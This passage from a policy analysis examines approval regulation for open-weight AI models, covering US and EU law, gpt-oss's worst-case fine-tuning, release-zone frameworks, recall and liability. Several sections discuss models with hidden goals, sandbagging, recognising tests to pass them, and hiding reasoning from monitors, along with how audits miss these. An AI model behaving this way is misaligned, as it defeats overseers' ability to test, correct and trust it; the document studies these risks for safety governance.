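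A Senate draft had included a similar override. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to combine the override with a power to block unsafe models. Two days later, a group of advocacy organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to the Senate's leaders to object and to ask for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

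The states have so far chosen lighter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The federal government has reviewed models without a new law. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI would comply with a voluntary executive order. That month the government also used export controls to force a released frontier model off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. An order to withdraw a model works only while the developer controls it.

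The Wall Street Journal reported on 4 August 2026 that the government's voluntary testing framework exempted American open-weight models. This seems backwards, because testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. If American open-weight models were much less capable than hosted ones, the exemption would be easier to defend, but a capability threshold would also exempt them and would still apply to a more capable open model later.

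Federal policy has since become stricter for frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told these developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also say the MONITOR Act in effect writes the administration's current approach into law.

A legal power to block models will have little effect if the regulator can't evaluate them in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal that relies on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so the government could plausibly test their models itself. But an approval requirement for releasing model weights would also have to cover any smaller developer whose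 model was capable enough to be dangerous.

### Large firms and small developers

Approval could protect the largest companies from competition. A $10 million application would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but double the cost of a $10 million one. Hinton's comparison with drugs suggests a far higher cost. Developers that give their weights away also have fewer ways to recover that cost. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), which opposed restrictions on open models, argued that these models increase competition, so an expensive approval process could remove some of the large firms' strongest rivals. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar, summarises the related suspicion that some calls to regulate open weights protect profitable business models more than they protect the public.

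Even the sympathetic studies accept much of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs may benefit existing large companies, and AI Now calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may even depend partly on an industry having few firms, because a regulator can watch a few much more easily than hundreds.

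The usual reply is to exempt small developers or ask less of them. *Certified Safe* would cover only models that take very large amounts of computing power to train, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act set duties by the developer's size. These limits would spare most open developers, but computing power and developer size are both poor guides to the danger of an irrevocable release. A small company's model can spread as widely as a large company's, and *Certified Safe* lists its computing threshold as a possible weak point.

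It would be better to base the threshold on what a model can do and to have the government pay for most of the testing. A small developer with a very capable model would still face a delay, but would not face a bill that only a large company could afford.

### Weights as speech

America's First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they make them from. If courts agreed, the government would have to show that a licensing rule served a compelling purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary.

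An earlier dispute about computer code gives the objection some support. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to share an encryption program. The State Department refused permission under its export rules, and he sued. According to another Lawfare essay, a district court held that both the program's source code and his academic paper about it were speech. Like a developer who publishes weights, Bernstein wanted to give other people something that a computer could run.

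One reply is that nobody can read a model's weights and learn what the developer meant to say, whereas people write and can read source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that an answer such as ChatGPT's opinion that Paul is the best Beatle does not communicate one person's view to another, since everyone at OpenAI might reject it. Another reply, from Peter Salib, is that the First Amendment still covers AI outputs, but limits their regulation less strictly, as it does for tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers.

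These replies are stronger for a model's answers than for the decision to publish the model. A researcher who releases weights may well be communicating with other researchers, whatever the model later produces. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but still classifies a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. The essay on the best Beatle concedes that weights have some First Amendment protection.

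In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. These protections would make a licensing system more likely to survive in court, but some would conflict with the FDA's approach, which requires the company to prove its case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected and that a court must decide promptly.

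Who had the burden of proof would matter a great deal for hidden goals. If the government had to prove that a model had a hidden goal, it would have to allow many models that had one, because even the best audit tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested often missed planted secrets. No model could pass if the developer had to prove that the model had no hidden goal. A workable rule would probably require the developer to complete specified tests, and the government to show promptly why the results were not good enough.

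AI Now suggests that controlling the sale of a product may raise fewer free-speech problems than controlling its marketing. Controlling sales would not help with open weights, because developers usually give them away.

### Foreign models

An American approval system would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing weights. If it blocked an American model, users could download a less tested foreign one. They would be no safer, and American developers would lose influence over how people build and check open models. Carpenter and Ezell accept that AI companies might also move to countries with weaker rules, and they consider international agreement much more important for AI than for drugs.

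How much this weakens the case for approval depends on the danger. Blocking a new American model that could help criminals break into computers would prevent little harm if a foreign model with the same ability were already public. But a hidden goal comes from a model's own training, so a public foreign model does not make an American model's hidden goal any less dangerous. Blocking the American model could still backfire if its users switched to a foreign model more likely to have such a goal.

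A regulator could compare each new model with those already available and block only the ones that added significant danger. But small increases could add up over many releases, as they can with 510(k) clearance. The regulator would therefore also need a fixed limit on danger, which would apply even if foreign developers had already published models that exceeded it.

Foreign rules may also become stricter. European drug regulation was once weaker than American regulation, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards the American standard. But that took decades, and an open-weight model can spread around the world in a day.

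### A safe harbour for open developers

Open developers have good reason to want a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from lawsuits if they have followed specified steps. A developer whose model had passed every required test could still be sued over a version that a stranger had altered. Without some protection, a cautious company might never publish weights, even when the benefits were much larger than the risks.

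The Institute for Security and Technology argues against a blanket safe harbour, because liability for severe harm gives companies a reason to take their other duties seriously. The Sprint Fidelis lead, which FDA approval shielded from most lawsuits, shows the danger of granting protection too easily. A safe harbour for open weights after an equally thin review would make it harder to sue, and lawsuits are the only remedy after harm that still exists in principle.

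A narrower rule could protect the developer when somebody else's changes caused the harm, but not when the fault was already in the published weights. The developer would then remain responsible for a hidden goal from the original training. Courts could check whether the original weights had the fault by running them under the same conditions, although this test would be less reliable if the model could detect that it was being tested. The developer would also lose its protection if it had hidden test results from the regulator, as Boeing may have done with the simulator session on MCAS.

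## Testing an open-weight model before release: gpt-oss and later models

No American law requires approval before a developer publishes a model's weights, so each developer decides what evidence is enough. OpenAI described its evidence in detail when it released the open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the model for harm, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access.

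In April 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. It went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b that people had already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

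### Estimating the worst case

Developers of open models had usually tested how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that an attacker can train the refusals away. Their team at OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it. The team retrained the model until it almost never refused, then trained it further in each field. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

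OpenAI already had a threshold called High capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged o3, one of its hosted models, to be below that threshold, so the team compared gpt-oss with it. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss came within about a point of o3 on one and scored lower on the others. All the models beat a strong individual expert's 63% on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory know-how. But on questions about errors that scientists had planted in laboratory procedures not available online, no model reached a strong expert's 36.4%. On four more tests, run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, the retrained model did about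 as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field, and the company published the weights.

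These results could understate what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues had small sets of training data and gave the model fairly simple tools, and most of their tests measured steps towards an attack instead of an attack itself. The comparison with other open models, however, probably overstated the danger that gpt-oss added, because the team did not retrain those models, and retraining would likely have made them more dangerous.

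The comparison also changed while OpenAI was making it. At first the main rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally stronger. Then other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were competitive with gpt-oss in biology, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. The release looked less risky than before only because rivals had released their models first. Because small increases in risk can add up over many releases, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well.

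### Outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its retraining method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. These led it to add the test with planted errors and more training data on correcting laboratory procedures. OpenAI did not adopt an urgent recommendation to use stronger supporting software in every evaluation. Doing so might have raised the model's scores, but OpenAI expected little further gain.

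This criticism was useful, but approval regulation would involve much more. The reviewers of gpt-oss could only advise, and the company that wanted to release the model made the decision.

### Abilities and goals

OpenAI tested for misuse, a harm it could name, just as Merck tested its rotavirus vaccine for intussusception. The model card also reports tests of harmful content, resistance to trick prompts, handling of conflicting instructions, factual accuracy and bias, but no test for hidden goals.

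The misuse tests still provide some indirect evidence. A model that fails at every simulated network attack could probably do little damage by hacking, whatever its goals. This argument would be weak if the model might have been failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. But OpenAI had trained the model to succeed, and training seems to work well against sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that other researchers had secretly trained to underperform. Further training on a single correct answer to a test question restored their full performance. A model that hid its abilities for reasons of its own might be harder to correct.

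*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The tests of gpt-oss are a partial exception, because testers can learn the limits of a model's abilities by training it to do its best and seeing where it still fails. They have no similar method for learning its goals, because a model with a hidden goal may already be behaving well.

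Limits on what models can do will also protect people less as models improve. Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Once developers can no longer show that an open model is too weak to do serious harm, they will need much better evidence about its goals.

OpenAI applied no direct training pressure to gpt-oss's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. The company had found that penalising a model for bad thoughts could teach it to hide them and still misbehave. It wanted outsiders to be able to monitor the reasoning after release, which could help them find a hidden goal.

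### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b has. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the announcement as a launch post, not a technical report. Most of it lists benchmark gains that nobody outside the company could check until the weights came out, but one section explains how Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

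Moonshot therefore reduced a danger that OpenAI had mainly measured, but the reduction may not last. Outsiders find it hard to teach a model dangerous knowledge it never learned, but with a little further training they can often remove safeguards that the developer added late. By Maier's account, Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, mainly in its later training, so outsiders may be able to recover much of the hacking skill. Retraining the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, could show how much, though this would test only for misuse.

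Another Chinese company, Z.AI, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, and wider hosted access followed. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company could therefore learn from real use while it could still withhold the weights, much as an airline regulator could learn from a small fleet before allowing a larger one.

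### Release zones and stricter thresholds

Z.AI also helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, together with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after outsiders have modified the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra safeguards | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted users, or host the model while evaluating it for release |
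| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger | Suspend or postpone release |

A hosted model in the yellow zone can stay in use while its developer checks users' identities and filters their requests. The developer can't enforce either safeguard once the weights are published, so Tse and colleagues recommend setting lower thresholds for open-weight models. A hacking score that would be acceptable for a hosted model could then put an open-weight model in the yellow zone. They also recommend judging an open-weight model by the highest capability a well-resourced team could reach by retraining it, which OpenAI tried to estimate for gpt-oss.

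The zone also depends on who might misuse the model, where people will run it and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh these factors together, without a separate test for each. They accept that different developers may reach different conclusions about the same model. This flexibility makes the framework much easier to satisfy than the limit in Merck's rotavirus trial, which FDA's advisers had approved before the first infant enrolled. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only recourse under the framework is to ask hosting sites and other users to respond.

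### The case for leaving out loss of control

Tse and colleagues do not include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, in their list of open-weight risks because of a lack of evidence. They promise to add it if evidence appears that open release makes it worse.

There are good reasons for this position. A hidden goal comes from training, so publishing the weights cannot create one. A model inside a leading laboratory may have access to the company's code and computers, where it could do more damage than on an ordinary user's machine. Publication also lets many more researchers look for the goal.

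However, whether open release makes a hidden goal worse also depends on what people can do after they find it. Suppose a hosted model and a published model have the same hidden goal, and people discover it in both after six months. The host switches its model off. If people keep using the published one for another two years, it has five times as long to do harm. Tse and colleagues already count this difference as a risk of open release for ordinary flaws. A hidden goal is also a flaw, so their reason for lower thresholds should apply to it too.

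The lack of evidence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because developers cannot see how people use a published model and small incidents could easily go unrecorded. Parts of the framework already treat the danger as real, since its red lines include loss of control and it lists a misaligned model as a possible source of harm. But a developer could follow its list of open-weight risks closely and still never look for a hidden goal.

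The position would be easier to defend for models too weak to do much harm on their own. For more capable models, the framework would be more consistent if it treated loss of control as it treats misuse, with a lower threshold when the developer plans to publish the weights.

### Audits of planted goals

In a 2025 experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its training process by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the hidden aim, and three found it.

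That result is encouraging, but it came from one model, which did have a hidden goal. An auditor who flagged every model would never miss a hidden goal, so it also matters how often auditors flag a model that isn't hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore included normal models in their sandbagging experiment. Their auditors had 160 hours of work to classify five models, two of which were sandbagging. They got only one right, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three normal ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they got two right. The people who trained these models were trying to fool the auditors, so accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect.

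On the hardest of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues later built, their AI investigator succeeded in only about 22% of runs, averaged over all the tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a better result from a method based on further training. The researchers screened 13 models from the same collection, kept the 7 that clearly showed their planted behaviour, and exposed the behaviour in all 7. But a method that works only 65% of the time would expose all 7 in about 1 of 20 such experiments. The screening also removed models whose behaviour was weak or inconsistent, and a real hidden goal might be both weak and inconsistent.

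False alarms are also a problem. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from a model with no planted behaviour and judged whether the model was hiding something. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor cleared it in only 8% of trials, usually claiming wrongly that the model had a goal of keeping users engaged. Under two other sets of instructions, the auditor cleared the model in 49% and 53% of trials.

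Sheshadri and colleagues think planting a behaviour changes only a small part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a goal that developed gradually during ordinary training.

### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a clean audit on the odds that a model has a hidden goal:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a clean result with a hidden goal) / (chance of a clean result without one)

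Suppose an audit catches three in four hidden goals, the success rate of the teams in the 2025 experiment, and never raises a false alarm. The fraction is then 0.25/1, so a clean result divides the odds of a hidden goal by four. False alarms make a clean result less informative, because models without hidden goals pass less often. The last column of the table assumes that the audit wrongly flags 47% of these models, as the AI auditor did under the most favourable instructions.

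| Probability of a hidden goal before the audit | After a clean audit without false alarms | After a clean audit with 47% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.47% |

With so many false alarms, an accusation is also weak evidence. It would raise the probability that a model is guilty from 10% to only 15%. A regulator would reject nearly half of the innocent models if it blocked every accused one, but it would have no reason to require the audit if it ignored accusations.

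Several audits would help if they were independent. If each could catch three hidden goals in four, five clean audits would reduce a 50% probability of a hidden goal to about 1 in 1,000. But if one hidden goal in ten were of a kind that none of the audits could detect, the probability would stay above about 9% however many audits the model passed. Adding a different kind of audit would therefore help developers more than repeating the same one.

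The starting probability that a model has hidden goals matters as much as the audit. Nobody has a good estimate of it, because AI developers have no record of how often earlier models had hidden goals. Two people could accept the same audit and disagree about release because one started at 1% and the other at 50%.

### When the model can recognise a test

A drug does not behave better because it is in a trial, but an AI model with evaluation awareness may. A partial correction to the usual statistics is possible if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of n tests. Only n(1 − r) tests then provide information, and the rule of three gives a highest plausible failure rate of

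3 / (n(1 − r))

For 3,000 clean tests, that limit is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them, 1 in 100 if it recognises 90%, and 1 in 10 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The formula also assumes that the tests the model fails to recognise resemble real use. That assumption may be wrong, because tests of dangerous behaviour, such as disabling monitoring, may be the easiest to recognise.

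Testers usually do not know r, and more testing may not help. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having no hidden goal, a 25% chance of having one and misbehaving in 1% of tests, and a 25% chance of having one but recognising and passing every test. A thousand clean tests nearly eliminate the second possibility but do not change the ratio between the other two. The probability of a hidden goal falls from 50% to 33%, and another million clean tests would leave it there.

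Testing could even make matters worse if a developer retrains a model after every failure and publishes the first version that passes. Retraining may remove the hidden goal, or it may only teach the model to recognise tests, and the model would pass either way.

This concern already applies to current models. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Testers can at least try to bring out such abilities by training the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but a hidden goal can itself lead the model to pass the tests.

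Examining a model's internal activity could help, because a goal might leave traces there even while the model behaves well. Taylor and colleagues found this approach more promising than questioning the models, but it also produced false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for examining internal activity raised the investigator's success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, the investigator did about four percentage points worse with the tools.

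## What can replace surveillance, recall and liability once weights are public

If a hidden goal can lead a model to pass its tests, developers who publish its weights have weak evidence of safety before release and few remedies afterwards. In most of the earlier cases, approvers could rely on stronger evidence, remedies after approval, or both.

| Case | Did approvers know which harm to look for? | Did tests resemble use? | Can people see the harm early? | Can anyone retrieve the product? | Who pays for the harm? |
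|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaTeq vaccine | Yes, from RotaShield | Yes | Yes, within weeks of a dose | Unused doses only, but the risk soon passes | In the US, a no-fault federal fund |
| Vioxx | They had reason to suspect it | Partly; most trials were short | No, it resembled ordinary heart disease | Yes, patients stopped taking it | Merck, through a settlement |
| Sprint Fidelis lead | Yes | No, nobody tried it in patients first | Yes, at a hospital that kept good records | Rarely, because removal is risky | Medtronic, through a settlement |
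| 737 MAX | Yes, but Boeing underrated it | Partly, in a simulator | Only after a crash | Yes, by grounding | Boeing |
| Live polio vaccine | Yes | Not for spread between people | Slowly; most infections paralyse nobody | Unused vials only | Usually the injured families |
| Weed-eating insects | Mostly | Mostly | Slowly; few people look | Almost never | Whoever suffers the damage |
| Open-weight model with a hidden goal | No | Not if the model recognises tests | Only if outsiders notice it | No | Unclear |

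The insects are the closest match to open weights. Nobody could recall them, but the main danger was what they would eat, and researchers could measure that in a cage. Misuse of an open-weight model is similar because developers can name the harm and test for it by training the model to be as harmful as possible. A hidden goal is a harder problem on every point in the table.

### Surveillance without logs

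Suppose a model leaves a security hole in one of every thousand programs it writes. Each user would see an ordinary bug, just as each doctor with a patient on Vioxx saw an ordinary heart attack. A company that hosts the model could look for a pattern across millions of programs, but nobody can do that when people run the model on their own machines.

Some partial replacements exist. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, checking publicly shared modified versions, and pooling warnings about incidents. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could also keep logs, which would cover many ordinary users but nobody who runs the model privately. Casper and colleagues describe ways to build an identifying mark into a model's weights, or to infer from the weights which earlier model it came from. These methods could show which model was behind an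 incident, but only after someone had noticed it.

Open weights have one advantage for surveillance because thousands of outsiders can examine the model without the developer's permission. They can retrain it, study its internal activity and run tests that a host might forbid. They also have no product to protect. That independence matters a lot, since the VIGOR article left out three heart attacks and Boeing had no record of telling the FAA about its alarming simulator test.

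Outsiders already find some faults on a large scale. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a public database from the security company Protect AI, which had scanned 1.4 million model repositories by April 2025. By January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models as unsafe. But the scanner checks for known kinds of fault, such as a file that can run a stranger's code when someone loads it, and a hidden goal has no known signature to check for.

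Widely downloaded models are not necessarily examined closely either. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026, an average of about two million each. Most people who downloaded them probably wanted to use the models, not audit them. Casper and colleagues list the cost of testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, especially when testers also have to retrain them.

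The public can examine the weights only after publication, when the release cannot be undone. A developer could get much of the benefit of public scrutiny before publication by giving many independent auditors full access to the weights. The auditors would need to be free to report what they found, or their scrutiny would lack the independence that makes it valuable.

### Recall by other means

Medtronic could write to doctors about the Sprint Fidelis, and the FAA knew which airlines had the 737 MAX. Nobody has a similar list of who uses a published model. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that records of where models come from are scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and academic papers, and that nobody requires developers to complete them. A developer who discovered a hidden goal in its model would have no reliable way to find the products that contained the model.

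Takedowns by hosting sites stop only casual users. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined models whose safeguards had been removed. Compressed copies that people had posted under other accounts and on other sites remained available after the original was taken down.

Many models stay in use after public warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22%, in the code of at least one public software project. People had also trained 419 other models from flagged ones. One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories.

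These counts don't show that warnings fail. Some projects may be abandoned, others may have dropped a flagged model before the count, and a developer who loads a risky file safely has less reason to replace it. But Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence in the code patterns they analysed that developers checked where a model came from.

A developer can also publish a corrected model and hope that people switch. Criminals who want help with hacking will keep the old one, but if a model has a hidden goal that may work against its own users, most of them would want a replacement once they heard the warning and believed it. The developer would still have to know how to remove the goal rather than teach the model to hide it better.

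People eventually stop using old models even without a warning. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers. Use of models from 2019 peaked about four years after release, compared with about 18 months for models from 2023. A model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, was 23% shorter for each later year of release. If that trend held, models released five years later would last about a quarter as long.

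The true trend may be less steep. The data end in 2025, so they can't include a 2023 model whose use will peak in 2027, although the result held up when Trišović set minimum ages for the models. Scientific papers also reveal little about use by criminals, or by a company that installed a model years ago and forgot about it. And a model can still have many users after its use falls below half its peak.

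A company that hosts a closed model can end all use of it by shutting it down. According to *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), 34% of the papers that used major companies' closed models had used at least one that was no longer running by June 2026. This is a serious loss for scientists who want to repeat an experiment, and a good reason for them to prefer open weights.

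### How much a missing recall matters

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a model has a defect with probability p, and a defective model does harm h each month. If the developer can withdraw the model after D months, the expected harm is phD. If copies stay in use for L months, the expected harm is phL. For the two to be equal, the open model's chance of a defect has to be lower:

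p(open) = p(hosted) × D/L

In an invented example, D is 6 months, L is 60 months and h is $10 million a month. If a hosted model has a 1% chance of the defect, its expected harm is 0.01 × $10 million × 6, or $600,000. Publishing the weights replaces D with L and raises the expected harm to $6 million. To bring it back down to $600,000, the developer would need to reduce the chance of the defect to 0.1%.

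For rare, random failures, ten times as many clean tests could support a failure rate one-tenth as high. Hidden goals are harder to rule out. If an audit that catches three in four hidden goals finds none, the odds that the model has one fall only by a factor of four, so a tenfold reduction would take two independent, clean audits of this kind.

The factor of ten depends heavily on what users do. In the next table, L is the number of months of full use that would do the same total harm.

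| What happens | D | L | How many times lower p must be for the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps using the open model for five years | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| Half the users switch after a warning at six months | 6 | 33 | 5.5 |
| Use of the open model halves every year | 6 | about 17 | about 3 |
| Nobody notices the defect in either model for five years | 60 | 60 | 1 |

In the last row, the power to recall is worth nothing because nobody uses it. Vioxx was close to this case for its first five years on the market. The middle rows suggest that good warnings and quick obsolescence could make up for much, but not all, of the missing power to recall.

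Requiring equal expected harm is also stricter than the FDA's standard for drugs, because it ignores benefits. If the open model in the example brought $1 million of benefits a month, that would be ten times its expected harm of $100,000 a month, and the benefits would last as long as the copies did. A developer could then reasonably publish a model riskier than its hosted equivalent.

The calculation assumes that harm builds up month by month. If it comes all at once, in an amount H, recalling the model afterwards can't reduce it, so D and L no longer matter and the expected harm is pH for both models. Hosting reduces this only if somebody finds the defect and switches the model off before the disaster. If the chance of that is q, the hosted model's expected harm is p(1 − q)H, so even a 50% chance only halves it. For a model that hides its goal until it acts, q could be close to zero.

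The lack of recall therefore matters most for gradual, visible harms and least for the sudden takeover that people often cite as the reason to fear open weights. If a model might do enormous harm in a single day, its developer needs very strong evidence of safety before running it at all, even if the weights stay private.

### Liability after others alter the model

Liability gives developers a reason to check for defects more carefully before release, though it can't retrieve a copy afterwards. That reason will soon be stronger in Europe. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, and its maker can owe compensation for a defect even without having been careless. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after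 that date. Some countries may miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before it.

These rules would have helped the Sprint Fidelis patients, who lost partly because they could not see the approval files. A European court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product is defective if the company refuses. When a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, claimants need to show only that a defect is likely, and do not have to explain how an AI system works internally.

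Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part the modification did not affect. The original developer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist at release. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

This division works well for safeguards that a stranger removed. It is harder to apply to a hidden goal from the original training. The developer can't say that the goal arose later, but retraining may have made the model more likely to act on it. The modifier would also struggle to identify a part of the model that retraining didn't affect, because retraining can change weights throughout the model.

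Many open-weight developers may never face such a claim, because the EU exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for other researchers would normally be exempt. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, the company is liable rather than the university. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) interprets the rules as applying fully when a developer distributes open weights as part of a commercial offering.

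Liability is harder to determine when a company gives away its weights and sells hosted access to the same model. Free supply can still be commercial under the directive, so the company may be liable, but courts will have to decide. They will also have to decide whether weights count as open-source software when the developer keeps the training data and code private. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in the EU's AI Act, where a strict definition of open source would leave most current open-weight models without an exemption.

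A more basic problem is that developers may also not be liable for harm caused by hidden goals. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That means the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer who skipped the best audits could not use this defence. But a developer who ran them all without finding the hidden goal might not have to pay damages, even if the goal later led to thousands of injuries.

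Publishing the weights could even make this defence easier to use. The relevant period includes the time when the product is under the manufacturer's control. A host keeps control, so it would have to respond if, a year after launch, researchers found a way to detect the goal. A developer who publishes the weights may give up control on the first day, although a court might count the ability to issue updates as control. A member state can remove the defence for particular kinds of product for a good public reason, and open-weight models above some level of capability would be sensible candidates.

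The directive also lets people claim only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. If a model broke into a company's computers, the company would have to sue under another law. Claims usually expire ten years after the product reaches the market, which should be long enough for most models.

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring them back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. Brando Benifei, who supports new rules, discussed with Jahangir how difficult it is to decide who along the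 chain of developers and users should be responsible (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* objects that broad liability favours closed models, because open developers can't see or control what others do with their models. The narrow safe harbour described earlier would meet this objection by protecting developers from liability for other people's changes, while leaving them liable for defects in the published weights.

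Some duties suit developers of open-weight models better than others. One option in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) is to require the original developer to test whether later modifications could make the model more dangerous. An open-weight developer can run these tests before release. Another option is to refuse access to anyone who has misused a model before, which is impossible once the weights are public.

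### Insurance, bonds and compensation funds

A developer can't pay more than it has. If a company with $100 million causes $10 billion of harm, its victims recover at most 1% of their losses, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company little reason to worry about the other 99%.

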